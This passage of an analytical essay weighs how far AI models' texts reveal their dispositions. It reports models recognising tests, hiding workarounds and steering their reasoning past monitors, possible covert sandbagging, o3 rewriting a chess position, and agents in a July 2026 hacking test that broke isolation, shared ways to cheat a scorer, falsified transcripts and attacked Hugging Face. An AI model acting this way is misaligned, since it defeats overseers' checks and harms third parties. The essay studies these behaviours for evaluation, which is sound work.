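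Röttger and colleagues then reworded the question in ten ways that kept its meaning. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when they asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when they asked for its "view". It contradicted itself like this on 23 of the 62 statements, and a small model from Mistral did so on 14. Yet both models stayed in the left-wing, libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Rozado's similar finding that models' political leanings keep the same direction across different questionnaires. A reader could therefore put much more trust in the claim that GPT-3.5 leaned left than in any single opinion it gave.

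*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues retested this and also found unequal values when they used a four-point scale that forced a preference. When they added a fifth option, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

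Khan and colleagues conclude that the format largely created the preferences. That is plausible, but GPT-4o's neutrality may be just as superficial. A company would want its chatbot to say that all lives matter equally, so a model with a hidden bias and a model without one would probably both choose "No preference". A better test would ask the model to divide a fixed sum between hospitals in different countries, without mentioning the value of a life. Khan and colleagues say that their results don't make such evaluations fundamentally invalid.

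Wording still matters for newer models. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5.4 whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. On two sets of test transcripts, the model almost never identified a test when asked about the motivation for the exchange, but did so about nine times in ten when asked about its origin. These questions differ slightly in meaning, since a test can imitate a practical task, so some of the change may be reasonable. The lower rate of attacks when UK AISI ruled out the internet was also a response to wording, and a welcome one.

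Stability can mislead when training has taught every model the same reply. Röttger and colleagues sampled answers in which models avoided choosing an option and found that 95 percent included something like "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". This disclaimer is very stable, but it reveals little about how one model differs from another.

### Detail and cost

Specific details, such as a target, a time or a means, make a text stronger evidence when harmless authors would be unlikely to know them or bother to include them. The photographs enclosed with the 1988 letter to a presidential candidate are an example. The kidnapping dates in Gilberto Valle's chats show that specific details can also mislead.

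Specific details in a threat are even weaker evidence when a language model wrote it, because the model can add a street name and a date as easily as it can write the threat itself. Details are informative mainly if they are true and weren't in the prompt. For example, the real address of an engineer nobody had mentioned would need an explanation, while an invented address shows that the model can write fluently.

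A text is stronger evidence of its author's views if the author stands to lose something by producing it, such as a job or a friendship. People rarely sacrifice much to express a view they don't hold, so a Muscovite who publicly condemned the purges in 1937 was almost certainly sincere. The test misleads when the author gets something in return. A commentator who loses his newspaper column over outrageous remarks may gain a much larger audience online, and a recruit may denounce his own family to win the trust of a gang. Language models usually lose nothing by what they write, so readers can seldom use this test on them.

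### Expecting to be watched

Authors have less reason to pretend when they believe nobody is watching. A private diary is therefore usually better evidence of its writer's opinions than a speech, although some people write diaries for the public to read after their deaths. With language models, the main worry is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

Li and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, some from each source. Each model's score was how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Scores ranged from 76 to 89 percent, compared with 50 for guessing, and the newest model from each of three leading companies scored higher than its predecessors. The transcripts of real use came from public collections, so the models might do better or worse on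 a company's own traffic.

Summerfield and colleagues object that sorting other people's transcripts is different from knowing one's own situation. A program can sort photographs of gardens from those of kitchens without detecting whether its own computer is indoors. Li and colleagues would accept much of this, because they claim to measure only what models can recognise when asked, and leave open whether models detect tests unprompted or act on what they detect.

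Models' written reasoning sometimes includes unprompted suspicion that they are being tested. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks in a simulation, it found signs of evaluation awareness in the reasoning of 9.6 percent of Astra's runs, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Apollo's tests, suspicion appeared in 41.1 percent of Astra's runs and 27.7 percent of runs by the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6 percent. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, partly because testing had lasted only three days.

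OpenAI reasonably replies that in its own simulation, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol on tasks where neither model voiced any suspicion of being tested. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore treats the rate at which models mention being tested as a lower bound on the rate at which they recognise it, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cautions that such mentions may be an unreliable measure.

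It is also unclear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that adding remarks about being tested to a model's reasoning had little effect on openly available models. Schoen and colleagues found that such reasoning made covert misbehaviour less common, and Aranguri and Bloom found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. These researchers studied different models and behaviours, so they could all be right. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

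Awareness of being tested can also make a model's behaviour look worse than it would be in real use. During UK AISI's hacking exercises, Astra often raised the possibility in its reasoning that everything was simulated, and it sometimes pointed out real flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that nobody can be hurt, the attacks are much weaker evidence of danger. But UK AISI notes that other companies' models have called real parts of an environment simulated and then gone beyond their limits. A model's belief that it was in a simulation is therefore reassuring only if the model is seldom wrong about this.

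### Written reasoning is another text

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought is often more revealing than the answer, but it is also generated text and can leave out what determined the answer. In one experiment, models often changed their answers to match a hint without mentioning the hint in their reasoning.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's and less likely to contain incriminating information. In the system card, OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter and sometimes nearly empty reasoning. On coding tasks that could not be solved honestly, Astra often described its workaround as an ordinary reorganisation of the code, whereas Sol was more likely to write that it was bypassing a restriction. A reader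 who saw only the reasoning would have judged Sol more harshly because it was more explicit.

Astra also has far more control than Sol or GPT-5.5 over what it writes in its reasoning. Researchers gave the models problems along with rules for the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was roughly 1,000 tokens (fragments of text) long, Astra followed the rules in 60.9 percent of cases, Sol in 16.1 percent and GPT-5.5 in 1.7 percent. When told to think about anything except a history question, Astra described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then answered the question correctly.

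Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so these findings don't show that it hides its reasoning when left alone. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could conceal complicated reasoning inside ordinary prose, so a harmful task that needs a lot of working out would probably still leave a trace. But the newsletter Transformer quotes OpenAI as admitting that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that described written reasoning as a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. OpenAI now says it is important to develop ways of auditing models beyond reading their reasoning.

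Less revealing reasoning mainly weakens the evidence that a model is safe. Suppose that incriminating reasoning appears in 80 percent of an old model's sabotage attempts, 40 percent of a new model's, and 1 percent of either model's harmless runs. The likelihood ratio for an incriminating passage falls from 80 to 40, which is still very strong evidence of sabotage. The ratio for a clean transcript rises from about 0.2 to about 0.6, so a clean transcript now cuts the odds of sabotage by only two-fifths instead of four-fifths.

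### Choices with consequences

A text agrees with conduct if its author acts as the text suggests when the choice has real effects. A person's choice might affect his savings or safety, and a model's might delete files or send money to the wrong account. Conduct in such a task is usually stronger evidence of a disposition than a statement is, and testing conduct also identifies models that are polite in chat but misbehave when they use tools.

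Observers can mistake an error for a plan. In one study, researchers had models play chess against a much stronger program and counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the moves may simply have been bad. They accept the finding for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 percent of games.

To see how much the features matter, suppose that one model in a hundred would help an AI system take power, and that an evaluator collects three pieces of evidence about a particular model.

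| Evidence | Probability if the model is dangerous | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1% |
| Says that AI should rule, after a leading prompt | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 1.1% |
| Says so unprompted, across several rewordings | 20% | 2% | 10 | about 10% |
| Makes a harmful choice in a task with consequences | 50% | 2% | 25 | about 74% |

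The prior odds are 1 to 99, so the calculation is

1/99 × 1.125 × 10 × 25 ≈ 2.84

and odds of 2.84 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 74 percent. Without the statement that followed the leading prompt, the final figure would still be about 72 percent. With the harmful choice alone, it would be about 20 percent.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each one accounts for the evidence above it. For example, the ratio of 10 is too high if models that respond to a leading prompt by saying AI should rule are more likely to say so again later, whether or not they are dangerous.

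### Fifty answers to one prompt

Suppose the evaluator runs the leading prompt fifty times, and the model says each time that AI should rule. If she treats the answers as independent, she will multiply the odds that the model is dangerous by 1.125 fifty times, for a total factor of about 361, and conclude that the probability is 78 percent. That figure would rest entirely on one prompt that most harmless models would also have agreed with.

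Her mistake is easiest to see if each model either always goes along with the prompt or never does. Ninety percent of dangerous models always do, and so do 80 percent of harmless ones. The first answer shows which group this model belongs to, and the other 49 add nothing, so the ratio for all fifty is still 0.90 / 0.80 = 1.125. Real models are less consistent, so the extra answers help measure how often a model goes along with the prompt. But the prompt puts the same pressure on the model every time, so repetition can't separate the effect of that pressure from that of a dangerous disposition.

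Fifty rewordings of the prompt would be better, though they would also have much in common. The evaluator would learn more from a few very different situations, especially if some gave the model no reason to mention power.

### Silence and the attack on Hugging Face

Silence is stronger evidence of safety when dangerous authors are more likely to speak. In the example above, only 20 percent of dangerous models would write unprompted that AI should rule, so silence lowers the probability of danger only from 1 percent to about 0.8 percent. If 95 percent did, silence would lower it to about 0.05 percent. Nothing suggests that the rate is that high, and many human attackers never threaten their targets.

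A model may also have no hostile view to express. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

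Some of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. They tried to pass anyway and soon found a way to produce the required answers, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. That explanation doesn't involve hostility to Hugging Face or to people in general. Someone searching the messages for a manifesto would have been looking for the wrong thing, because in most of them the agents shared ways to cheat.

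METR's conclusion about the motive also depends on reading what the agents wrote. Its investigators had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse most of the material, and some of the attackers had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated. But the explanation fits what the attacking agents did, since agents that could already produce the answers had little reason to steal them.

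Some agents also risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the group. In a person, a sacrifice like this would suggest devotion to a cause. But some of these agents believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing an answer, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

A model's acknowledgement of a rule is weak evidence that it will obey the rule. Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but joined it anyway. In UK AISI's exercises, Astra frequently considered in its reasoning what was in bounds, and still often went out of bounds. At least one agent did act in line with its reasoning, calling another agent's activity malicious and refusing to take part, according to a passage that a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quoted on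 the forum LessWrong.
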